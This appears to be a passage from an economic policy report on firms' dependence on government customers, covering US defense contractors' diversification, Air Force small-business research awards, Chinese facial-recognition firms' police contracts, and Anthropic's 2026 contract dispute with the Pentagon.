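These two cases probably make conversion look worse than it was, because transit was a bad market for everyone. Federal transit subsidies fell from $5.6 billion in 1981 to $2.9 billion by 1988, and established manufacturers such as Pullman, Budd and General Motors left the business too. Other contractors' results were more mixed.

| Company | Civilian product | Result |
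|---|---|---|
| Rohr | Subway cars for San Francisco and Washington | Bid below its expected costs, delivered late and left the business in 1976 |
| Allied Signal | Electronic controls for transit cars | Led the North American market for about 15 years but barely broke even, and sold the business in 1988 |
| GE Aerospace | Factory-made housing | Lost its US market when federal subsidies ended in 1973, then made $6 million on 450 houses for Saudi Arabia |
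| Ingalls Shipbuilding | Offshore drilling rigs | Won 10 percent of the market from 1979 to 1982, but its total employment still fell by half |

Allied Signal's case is the most useful of these for separating the effects of a weak market from those of a defense background. Its controls worked and cities wanted them. Transit orders were too irregular to justify a separate division, so the company made the controls in its aerospace business, where staff were used to putting performance ahead of cost. Company officials told OTA that this habit spread to the transit work and made it hard to profit at prices that won orders.

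Accounting rules made the cost problem worse. The Pentagon had more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors, and contractors employed tens of thousands of people to answer them. Suppose a plant sells $100 million of equipment to the Pentagon and $20 million to airlines, and spends $12 million on the records and audits the Pentagon requires. If it spreads this cost in proportion to sales, it adds $2 million to the cost of its airline equipment, or 10 percent of its airline revenue. The Pentagon will often reimburse its share, but airlines can buy from a competitor that doesn't have these costs.

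Many firms therefore kept their military and civilian work apart. This protected civilian prices but made it harder to move people and equipment to civilian work when military orders fell. Rockwell's Collins division, which made electronics for military and civilian aircraft, shared research between the two businesses but separated almost everything else.

Firms also worried about losing control of their technology, because the Pentagon could demand the right to pass their technical data to competitors. They also had to repay part of the Pentagon's development costs when they sold products based on military technology to other customers. Contractors still work under special rules. Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists unique cost accounting practices, government reviews of its accounting and purchasing systems, required security controls, and limits on the use of classified information.

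A company with one main customer does not need a commercial sales force. When Raytheon, a missile and radar maker, entered civilian markets by acquisition, an executive explained that "we knew almost nothing about commercial marketing." *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry, makes the same point about aerospace firms in general, and adds that their precise construction conflicts with commercial demand for low cost. After the Second World War, the aircraft maker Convair lost heavily on kitchen ranges, freezers and buses.

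### Firms that succeeded, shrank or left

Raytheon developed a microwave oven from its radar work, but sold it mostly to restaurants and hospitals. In 1965 it bought the appliance maker Amana, which could lower the price and sell the oven to households. By 1990 nearly half of Raytheon's sales were nonmilitary. Diversifying protected shareholders more than workers, since Raytheon had dismissed 8,000 people, mostly from defense plants, as the Vietnam War wound down.

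Firms that made components found it easier to move to other customers. Sundstrand, which supplied aircraft parts, went from as much as 60 percent defense work to 25 percent between 1985 and 1990. In a 1991 survey of executives at 125 defense companies, half said they had tried a commercial venture in the previous five years, and half of those reported success. The executives were judging their own decisions, and some of the ventures were purchases of existing businesses, but the record is still much better than the rail car and bus examples suggest.

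Grumman did well with a different vehicle, but its customer was still the government. In 1986 it won a US Postal Service contract to build 99,150 aluminum mail trucks, designed to last 24 years, and in 1990 the trucks brought in $391 million. Several other contractors also began selling to civilian agencies, where they could use their experience of selling to the government. Martin Marietta, for example, managed a $16 billion upgrade of airport weather and traffic systems for the Federal Aviation Administration.

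General Dynamics at first chose to shrink. It planned to have 63,000 employees by the end of 1994, down from 105,400 in 1987. It cut planned research spending by half, raised dividends and announced that it would sell Cessna, the small-aircraft maker it had bought five years earlier.

A few firms left the industry. Curtiss-Wright stopped making aircraft after the Second World War and survived, though *The Jetmakers* says firms most often left the industry by failing. General Motors and Texas Instruments could sell their defense businesses to Raytheon in 1997 because their other businesses could support them.

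The large contractors that remain still depend heavily on the state. Lockheed Martin made 72 percent of its 2025 sales to the US government, including 63 percent to the Pentagon. General Dynamics earned 69 percent of its 2024 revenue from the US government, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025). It had changed course in 1999 by buying the business jet maker Gulfstream, which together with a related aircraft services business produced 25 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). Firms that diversified successfully or left defense would no longer count as large defense contractors, so these figures don't show that every attempt to diversify failed.

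Many contractors looked for other customers, as resource dependence theory predicts, but the timing fits the theory less well. If managers value autonomy enough to give up some profit for it, as Pfeffer and Salancik argued, they should have kept their civilian ventures when military spending recovered. One GE Aerospace division had cut the Pentagon's share of its work from 100 to 50 percent between 1967 and 1980, yet GE lost interest in converting to civilian work once the Reagan buildup began. Boeing left the transit business as defense orders grew, and Ingalls went back to building mainly for the Navy. These firms seem to have wanted replacement income more than independence, as we would expect if they were simply pursuing profit.

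### What dependence does to investment and value

Abdurakhmonov, Ridge and Hill (2021), in *Unpacking Firm External Dependence*, studied US manufacturers' reliance on government contracts for revenue from 2009 to 2014. More dependent firms invested less, and the stock market valued them less favorably. According to Walton College, the University of Arkansas's business school, investors worry that a firm organized around one unusual customer will lose sight of the wider market. The harm was smaller when a firm sold to several agencies, added new contracts or had longer ones.

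Investors usually welcome a new government contract, as Alsup (2020) notes in *Don't put all your eggs in one basket*, an article for Hill's university, but they worry about a firm's reliance on such contracts. Alsup also specifies that the investment in question includes capital spending and research and development. If dependence reduces this spending, it becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts, because the firm has fewer new products to offer other customers.

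The cause could also run the other way, since a firm with poor commercial prospects may cut its investment and be left with the government as its main customer. A contractor may also spend less of its own money on research because the Pentagon pays for it.

*Uncle Sam Rising* (Josephson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reached a more favorable conclusion. It found that relying more on government revenue raised a firm's value, though not linearly, and also raised its risk. Its sample was broader, with 1,360 public companies from 2000 to 2017, according to the American Marketing Association's *Before You Make the Sale* (2019).

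Both results may be right, but for different levels of dependence. Walton College's *Finding the Goldilocks Zone* describes research by Falcone, Fugate and Waller in which return on assets rose and then fell as the government's share of sales grew. Falcone began studying the question after hearing from a small manufacturer whose government work was hurting its business. The firm had to redo buckles for the Air Force because of superficial scratches, according to TCU Magazine's *The Risks of Government Contracts*.

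Having other customers also has a drawback. Kisgen and Kong's *Cross-Subsidization in Conglomerate Firms* found that when federal spending changed, investment changed less in the government-dependent divisions of diversified companies than in similar independent firms. But the diversified companies also used money from one division to support another, and their operating performance suffered.

Selling to several agencies protects a firm if one of them loses its budget, but it gives less protection against a demand from the president, who can instruct most of those agencies at once.

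### Which customers came first

Boeing Vertol and Grumman had to learn a new business while their old one was shrinking. A company that starts with commercial customers already knows how to price and sell to them, but it has to keep the government's accounting rules and design habits from raising the cost of its other products. It can put the government work in a separate division or turn it down. OTA reports that some firms refused defense work because the audits were more trouble than the contracts were worth. Frontier labs start from the stronger position of already having commercial customers. Anthropic, for example, earned only a small part of its revenue from the government in 2026.

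A company with many customers can still have a division with only one. General Electric made about a sixth of its sales to the government in 1990, but its aerospace group was essentially a defense business. Employment at GE Aerospace in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, fell from 7,800 in 1986 to under 3,000 in 1991, and GE's sales of other products did little to help the town. The people who run an AI lab's small government business would likewise risk losing their jobs if the government stopped buying.

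## Air Force research contracts with set topics and open topics

According to the research prediction, government work also draws a company's research toward the state's needs and away from other uses. Comparing contractors with other firms is a poor test of this, because a company that chooses military research probably had different plans from the start. The US Air Force happened to create a much better test when it gave small research contracts to some firms and turned down others with almost the same scores. For a time it also ran two kinds of competition side by side, one for technology it specified and one in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need.

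### The program and the 2018 change

Both kinds of competition belonged to the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982 to support small technology firms. Eleven federal agencies spent $3.11 billion on it in 2018, including $1.32 billion from the Pentagon. A firm first competes for a small Phase 1 award to show that its idea could work, and then for a larger Phase 2 award to build a prototype. To use the result, the military has to sign a separate contract outside the program.

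The Air Force traditionally set very narrow topics, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Officials came to worry that these contracts produced little that anyone used, and that some firms, which critics called "SBIR mills", lived on one award after another. In May 2018 the Air Force added open topics, which did not specify a technology. It aimed them at firms that were already developing something for commercial customers and would use the award to work out whether the Air Force could use it too.

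An open award was worth about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months on a set topic. But open awards were easier to win. The average open competition had 275 applicants and 147 winners, while the average set topic had 14 applicants and two or three winners.

### Firms just above and just below the cutoff

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses Air Force records that include unsuccessful applicants' scores, which the Air Force never publishes. Rathje works for the Air Force. The main sample is 2,283 applications from 2017 to 2019 by firms that had never won an SBIR award. The study follows these firms until January 2023.

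Comparing winners with losers would overstate the awards' benefits, since better firms win more often and would have done better anyway. Researchers can use the scoring system to avoid this bias. Evaluators score each proposal independently on its technology, its team and its commercial potential. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds proposals from the highest total down until the money runs out.

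Suppose a topic has money for three awards, and the best four proposals score 88, 84, 79 and 78. The third firm wins and the fourth loses, but a one-point difference is almost no evidence of which company is better. If, across hundreds of topics, firms just above the cutoff later do much better than firms just below it, the award is the most likely reason. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is close to what we would have if the Air Force had drawn lots among the borderline firms.

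The method would fail if officials could move their favorites above the cutoff. We would then expect an unusual number of firms just above it, but Howell and colleagues found no such bunching. A single evaluator would also have had trouble controlling the result, because the separate scores often disagreed. About 81 percent of applicants had at least one score that belonged on the other side of the cutoff, such as a loser whose technology score was higher than the weakest winner's. Borderline winners and losers were also similar before they applied. Of 22 comparisons of their age, size, location and record, only one showed a clear difference, which is about what chance would produce.

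### What the awards changed

| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning on a set topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

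*Effects in percentage points, from Howell and colleagues. For set topics, the effects on patents and on further SBIR awards are only weakly significant, and the other three are indistinguishable from zero. A highly original patent draws on earlier patents from many fields.*

Winning an open award made a firm much more likely to sell to the military and more likely to attract private investors. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but Howell and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used only the two applicants on either side of each cutoff and when they used all 21,365 proposals in their data, which go back to 2003.

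The set topics fit the research prediction better, but they support only half of it. Winners patented less, which suggests that they moved away from other uses. The longer records give firmer evidence of this. From 2003 to 2019, winning on a narrowly specified topic lowered a firm's chance of later obtaining a highly cited patent by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 21 percent. But winners were no more likely to get a military contract outside the program, so there is no sign that their research became more useful to the customer that had specified it.

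These measures may understate the value of set topics. A better coating for aircraft could be valuable to the Air Force without interesting an investor or leading to a patent. A firm that sold the coating to Lockheed Martin as a subcontractor would probably not appear in the contract data either.

Howell and colleagues think the $50,000 itself mattered less than the prospect of a large customer, which a startup could show to investors. Winners could also hope for a Phase 2 award, which averaged about $830,000. The best-known winner is Anduril, a military technology startup whose first government contract was an open award in 2019. It had won at least $756 million in Pentagon contracts by the end of 2023, and the next year it beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin for a place in a drone aircraft program. Anduril already had venture capital and might have done as well without the award, so the borderline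 firms are better evidence.

### Why some firms keep winning

Winning on a set topic made firms more likely to win further SBIR awards. This lock-in could arise because the first contract gives a firm a reputation with officials or pays for staff who know how to write proposals. The same firms may instead keep winning because they are good at this kind of work and apply often, in which case the first contract has no effect on later awards.

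The cutoff comparison separates the two explanations. In the main sample, the effect of winning is large but only weakly significant. The estimate for 2003 to 2016, before open topics existed, is smaller and more reliable. In those years, 24 percent of applicants went on to win more than one further award, and winning a contract raised a firm's chance of doing so by about 6 percentage points. Most repeat winning therefore seems to reflect which firms apply, but winning a contract also makes further awards more likely, and this effect could build up over several awards.

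Howell and colleagues also looked for lock-in on set topics among firms that applied to both kinds of competition. They found none, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Open awards produced no lock-in, but the open program was only a few years old, and firms that specialize in winning its awards may still emerge.

The Pentagon's SBIR program is large enough, and offers enough similar contracts, that a small research firm can support itself on them. The share of its Phase 1 money going to firms that had won nothing from the program in the previous three years fell from about 35 percent in the mid-1990s to 20 to 25 percent by the 2010s. At the Department of Energy, the share was roughly half in 2019. An earlier study by Howell found that the Energy Department's awards increased patenting and venture funding. The department's topics are broader than the Air Force's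 set topics, and its awards are grants, without the prospect of a large government purchase afterward.

The largest contractors may have become insular in a similar way. In 1976, patents held by today's main contractors and the firms they later bought received 17 percent more citations from companies outside the group than the average patent in the same field. By 2019 they received far fewer than average. Howell and colleagues report 60 percent fewer, though *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, their summary for Microeconomic Insights, gives 40 percent. Mergers, changes in technology and dependence on the Pentagon could all have contributed, and this comparison has no cutoff to help separate them.

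### Whether the topics or the applicants made the difference

The cutoff comparison measures how each kind of award affected the firms that applied for it. It cannot show by itself that set-topic firms would have done better with an open award, because firms chose which competitions to enter. Open applicants were more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley, and 9.7 percent of them had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3 percent of set-topic applicants.

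Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 firms that had applied on set topics before 2018 and later applied on an open one. Winning an open award raised their chance of a military contract by 16 percentage points, so open topics also worked for the Air Force's usual applicants. The effect on venture capital probably depends on who applies. It was smaller and no longer significant once they controlled for the firms' age, size and technology, and in the main sample, too, open topics' advantage in attracting venture capital came from younger firms.

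Some set topics were also broader than others. *Opening up Military Innovation* used software that compares the meaning of texts, and counted a topic as broad if the proposals it attracted differed a lot from one another. Winners on the broadest third of set topics did better on patents than winners on the rest, by 6 to 8 percentage points. Both groups had the same rules and similar applicants, so this is the most convincing evidence that the wording of the topic matters. An earlier version of the paper also compared the open program with two other reforms that attracted similar firms but kept specific topics, and the open program again did better.

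Open awards were also shorter than set-topic awards, and winners had to look for someone in the Air Force who might buy the product. In later rounds, the Air Force offered to match money that firms raised elsewhere. Winning an open award still increased venture funding when the researchers left out investments that the Air Force had matched, but some of the benefit may come from these features rather than the open topics.

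### Whether public research money displaces private research

A customer that pays for research could also reduce the research a company does for itself. If missile engineers are scarce, those working on a government project are unavailable for other work. Public money could have the opposite effect if it pays for a laboratory that the company can also use for its own projects.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. They used changes in national defense budgets, which mostly follow wars, elections and other political events, because governments may otherwise give research money to industries that are already growing or to those in trouble, which would make its effect hard to isolate. For example, US defense research grew by a third between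 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks. Such an increase always affects aerospace much more than textiles, so if private research then also grows more in aerospace, the public money is a likely cause.

Moretti and colleagues found that public money increased private research. In their preferred estimate, a 10 percent rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies there to spend 5.2 percent more of their own money the next year. Suppose the government funds $1 billion of research in an industry and companies fund $2 billion. If the government added $100 million, companies would add about $104 million. If companies funded only $500 million, they would add about $26 million. For US aerospace, they estimate that $3.0 billion of defense research in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of additional private research.

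A war also raises expected sales of weapons, which could make companies do more research even without public research money. The estimates changed little when the researchers controlled for other military spending, though they could not fully rule out this explanation. Abdurakhmonov and colleagues found that manufacturers more dependent on government contracts invest less, but they measured sales to the government and not public funding for research, so both findings can be true.

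But Moretti and colleagues measured how much companies spent on research, not what the research was for. A contractor that spends its own money on a missile counts the same as one that spends it on a civilian engine. Public money can therefore increase a company's research and still draw it toward the customer's needs. The Air Force results suggest that this depends on how the customer specifies what it wants as well as how much it buys. A narrow request seems to pull research away from other uses, while an open one lets a firm sell the military a version of what it was already making. Government work can also serve civilian markets in other ways. For example, Chinese facial-recognition firms with police contracts went on to produce more commercial software.

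The Air Force's applicants had about 20 employees on average, and half had five or fewer. For a firm of that size, one contract can decide what everyone works on for months. A company with billions in commercial revenue would hardly change its research for $50,000, and it does not need an Air Force award to convince investors. Most applicants had also never had a Pentagon contract, so the study is better evidence of how a first award changes a firm's direction than of what happens after years of dependence.

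## Chinese facial-recognition firms with police contracts

The US Air Force gave small firms money and the prospect of later sales. A Chinese police department that buys facial-recognition software can also give its supplier surveillance data, which the firm would struggle to get anywhere else. The state then controls both the money and the data the firm needs, but the firm can also use the data in its commercial work. So, contrary to the research prediction, work for the state may not draw research away from other uses.

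### Why police data is worth having

A facial-recognition algorithm learns from examples, ideally video of the same faces from many angles. Chinese police collect such video from street cameras, and they may also hold pictures labeled with names. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, cite a 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang Province for a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. They also quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm, who said in 2019 that "government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

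A firm can use police video to train an algorithm that follows a face from one camera to the next, then adapt the algorithm to follow shoppers around a store. The firm might not be legally allowed to reuse the video, but this matters little if it can reuse the trained algorithm.

Like missile research, police work also takes up engineers. Beraja and colleagues represent this trade-off with two production functions:

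commercial software = F(government data, private data, other shared inputs, commercial staff and equipment)

government software = G(government data, private data, other shared inputs, government staff and equipment)

A firm can use the same data for its police and commercial products, but an engineer can work on only one of them at a time. More government data improves the algorithms, and handling it may teach the firm to manage large datasets. But the firm may also collect less data of its own and move staff to police work. If a firm with 100 engineers on commercial products moves 20 of them to a police contract, the other 80 must become 25 percent more productive to maintain commercial output. Whether the data helps them that much is an empirical question.

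### Police forces with many cameras and with few

Beraja and colleagues matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms to a database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They measured output using a government register where Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. A text classifier sorted the products by intended customer. It was right about 72 percent of the time, so the split between commercial and government software is approximate.

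Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with one another, because comparing firms with and without a contract would mix the effect of the data with that of the money, reputation and contacts a contract also brings. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median at the time of the contract, and data-scarce otherwise. They tracked each firm's output before and after its first police contract.

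| First police contract | Commercial products | Government products |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | +5.8 | +5.6 |
| Data-rich | +7.7 | +8.5 |
| Difference | +1.9 | +2.9 |

*Change in a firm's total software releases three years after the contract, from Beraja and colleagues.*

The differences equal 20 percent of firms' pre-contract output for commercial software and 52 percent for government software. The increase after a data-scarce contract is weaker evidence, because a growing firm would have released more software anyway. The gap between the two kinds of contract is more convincing, because both groups had won police work and their output had followed similar trends beforehand.

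Firms with data-rich contracts were also older and had already released more products, averaging about 27 compared with 21 for the others. But the result hardly changed when the researchers controlled for firms' age, funding and earlier output, or for the value of the contract and the wealth of the area. It also held for subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract. These firms had less to gain from the reputation a contract brings, so reputation is unlikely to explain the result.

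The main weakness is that the number of cameras is only a proxy for data. Beraja and colleagues could not observe what video each firm received or how the firm used it. But they found that firms with data-rich contracts also released more tools for storing and transmitting data, which suggests that they were handling more of it. Controlling for firms' earlier experience with such tools barely changed the commercial result, so better data management does not seem to explain most of the gain. The data and the trained algorithms are the most likely cause.

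More firms bid for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that firms compete for valuable contracts. The lower bids also complicate the price prediction, because a supplier may accept less money for a contract that also gives it data. A low price on such a contract is therefore poor evidence that the buyer used its power to push the price down.

Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms may also discourage others from entering the market. If so, exclusive data protects suppliers from competition and is more like the import quota in Stigler's example than a cash subsidy.

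### Unrest, police purchases and later protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines why the police bought facial-recognition technology and whether it helped them control unrest. It draws on news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. An extra 18 events of unrest (one standard deviation) led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts (about 0.20 standard deviations) in prefectures that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter. The police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones did desk work.

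Unrest and purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as rapid economic change. To account for this, the researchers used local weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, the weather in a particular place affects whether people there protest too, but it gives the police no obvious separate reason to buy software. This method produced a larger estimate, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

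Measuring the effect of police AI on later protest is harder, because the police buy AI where they already expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest increased in weather that normally makes it more likely. The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had previously bought one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large where they had bought more AI and cameras together. AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference, so the result is probably not due to better-run local governments buying more technology and also having less unrest.

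The estimate for AI alone is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though it is stronger after controlling for population. The data covers only unrest that reached the news. If police forces with more AI also kept more protests out of the news, the study would overstate the effect. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how politically sensitive they are, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

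### What the contracts did to the firms' research

*AI-tocracy* also followed firms whose first police contract came after a quarter of above-average unrest. Within two years, these firms had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five were commercial, three or four were for governments, and the rest had no clear customer. The firms became about three times as likely to start exporting, though very few did.

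Some of this may come from having a government contract of any kind, so the researchers compared these firms with others that had won contracts from schools, hospitals and similar buyers in places with as much unrest. The police suppliers still released 9.8 more products, but the difference fell to 4.0, and was no longer statistically significant, after controlling for the size of the firm and the contract. A version that used the weather to predict unrest gave a similar estimate of 4.1, which was significant. The researchers point out that controlling for the contract's value removes one way police work could help a firm. Even so, the smaller estimates seem a safer guide to the effect specific to police contracts.

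These findings support half of the research prediction. The police drew research toward their own needs. About 60 percent of the extra products from data-rich contracts were for governments, and firms whose contracts followed unrest released more surveillance software. But this did not draw research away from commercial uses, since commercial output grew too. Contracts that followed unrest were no worse for commercial software than other police contracts, and there was no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

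In the Air Force program, by contrast, firms that won awards on narrowly specified topics seem to have patented less. The police also wanted a particular product, so a specific request does not always reduce other research. The most likely reason for the difference is that many customers can use facial recognition, while very few can use a coating for military aircraft.

Counting commercial products may still understate how far the state steered these firms, because commercial software that tracks shoppers develops the same ability the police wanted. Both studies also cover only facial-recognition firms, so they cannot show whether police demand drew engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI. An earlier version of the first study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), included a theoretical model in which surveillance demand may promote growth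 while distorting innovation and crowding out other work.

### SenseTime's unpaid bills and new customers

Both studies follow firms for only two or three years after a first contract. SenseTime, a large Chinese facial-recognition company, has a longer record. According to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, a significant part of its past revenue came from "Smart City" projects, in which cities use AI to analyze camera footage and manage services.

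SenseTime has had great difficulty getting paid. At the end of 2025 its customers owed it 5.9 billion yuan, including 3.3 billion for work more than three years old. It had set aside 3.4 billion yuan, about two-thirds of that year's revenue, for bills it might never collect. SenseTime blames long approval procedures and tight budgets, especially among customers in the public sector or exposed to it, but does not say how much local governments owe.

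Late payment effectively cuts the price a supplier receives. If SenseTime could earn 8 percent a year on its money, 100 yuan paid three years late would be worth about 79 yuan today. This outcome fits the price prediction, but the cause seems to be customers that are short of money rather than a strong buyer bargaining hard.

SenseTime has moved into generative AI, including models that produce text and video and the computing services to run them. This business grew from 34.8 percent of revenue in 2023 to 63.7 percent in 2024 and 72.4 percent in 2025. It reached nearly 80 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing*. SenseTime's customers now include the phone maker Xiaomi, the carmaker BYD and Ping An Bank.

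SenseTime's results divide revenue by product rather than by type of customer, so these figures do not measure its dependence on the government. Computer vision, the business that includes facial recognition, fell from 27.8 to 21.6 percent of revenue in 2025, but its sales grew by 3.4 percent. SenseTime seems to have added new business while keeping its computer vision business.

The change fits the avoidance prediction, though SenseTime, like the American contractors, may have wanted new income more than independence. The move has also been expensive. SenseTime spent 3.8 billion yuan on research in 2025, three-quarters of its revenue, and lost 1.8 billion. It made a profit in early 2026, but would have made another loss without items such as gains on its investments in other AI companies.

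SenseTime became more dependent on China in 2025. Customers in mainland China provided 92 percent of its revenue, up from 85 percent a year earlier, and it received more in government grants. A single unnamed customer accounted for 19 percent of revenue.

US sanctions have made it harder for SenseTime to find business elsewhere. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to the company because of the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021, just before SenseTime listed its shares in Hong Kong, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. A supplier that works for one government can therefore lose access to technology and capital controlled by another, which may leave it more dependent on the first. Pfeffer and Salancik's point about conflicting demands applies here, but a firm that has already done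 the work cannot satisfy the other government simply by changing its mind.

### Many police buyers and no independent court

The Chinese police are less like a single buyer than the Pentagon is. *AI-tocracy* mainly uses contracts from individual prefectures, of which China has more than 300, and firms that won any contracts won about 26 on average. A firm that fell out with one police department over a demand could therefore try to sell to another, unless the demand came from the national leadership.

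The effect on commercial products also depends on whether a firm may reuse what it learns from government data. An American agency might let an AI lab process its classified documents but forbid the lab to train models on them. The lab would then get money but no data it could reuse in commercial products, and we could infer little about its research from the Chinese results.

The two studies cannot test the compliance and silence predictions, because neither measured how much of a firm's revenue came from the police or recorded a demand that a firm accepted or refused. Such a record would still be hard to interpret. Beraja and colleagues note that even China's most successful entrepreneurs cannot rely on their property rights, though they suggest that a state that needs AI firms has some reason to protect them. A Chinese company that objects to a demand cannot take the government to an independent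 court. If it stays silent, it may fear losing its contracts, but it may equally fear a state that could punish it even if it had none.

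## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two limits on their use, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. In March 2026 Anthropic took the government to an independent court, which the Chinese firms could not do. Both sides had to explain themselves to judges, which produced an unusually detailed record of what the government demanded and what Anthropic might lose by refusing.

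The Pentagon's demand is an imperfect test of the compliance prediction because, unlike the demand to hire women, it concerned what the customer could do with the product. If Anthropic had signed, that would have been weak evidence for the theory, since sellers often accept a buyer's terms. The refusal is more informative because it means the government had too little leverage over the company to get its way even in a contract dispute.

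### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of these facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which set out what neither side disputed.

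Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the military to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that operate without human involvement. In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon insisted on all-lawful-uses terms, which let the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

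Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal on practical grounds, telling officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, according to WFMD. If so, the dispute was mainly about who should decide how the Pentagon could use Claude, and both sides probably cared more about the precedent than about any use the Pentagon was planning.

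| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9, 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders all-lawful-uses terms into every Pentagon AI contract. |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. |
| February 26 | Amodei refuses in a public statement. |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company. |
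| March 3–4 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk. |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington. |
| March 26 | Lin, in San Francisco, suspends both February orders and one version of the designation. |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington leaves the other version in force. |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds its version of the designation by two votes to one. |
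| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

A supply-chain-risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, which excludes its products from covered defense work. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with this designation or with the Defense Production Act, which he said could force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Excluding Claude implied that the Pentagon could manage without it, while forcing Anthropic to provide it implied the opposite. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting, but also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

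The two courts reached different results partly because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin considered a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The appeals court considered a broader law, passed in 2018, and the majority held that it covers a supplier with good intentions. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that this reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

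In the meantime, the Pentagon does not buy from Anthropic. MeriTalk reported in April that, under the split rulings, contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and that other federal agencies may still work with the company.

### How much revenue was at stake

The $200 million was a ceiling on what the Pentagon might spend over two years, so Anthropic would have received an average of at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, when it announced a new round of funding, Anthropic put its run rate, meaning what it would earn in a year if it kept selling at its current pace, at $14 billion. The contract was worth at most 0.7 percent of that. A fast-growing company earns much less than its latest run rate over the preceding year, but even if revenue had averaged only $7 billion a year over the life of the contract, the share would have been 1.4 percent.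 Lockheed Martin, by comparison, made 63 percent of its 2025 sales to the Pentagon.

The contract leaves out what Anthropic earned through other companies that sold Claude to the military. The executives' sworn declarations from March, which The Standard summarized, cover more than the contract does.

| Business at risk | Executives' estimate | Share of a $14 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million in annual recurring revenue | 1.1% |
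| All expected public-sector business in 2026 | Over $500 million in annual recurring revenue | 3.6% |
| All customers, if the government's actions stood | "Multiple billions" of 2026 revenue | 14% or more |

*The last share takes "multiple billions" to mean at least $2 billion.*

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, also estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue depended on work for the Pentagon alone. These figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because Anthropic was asking for emergency orders and had to show that it would suffer serious harm to get them. The estimates also include sales Anthropic had not yet made.

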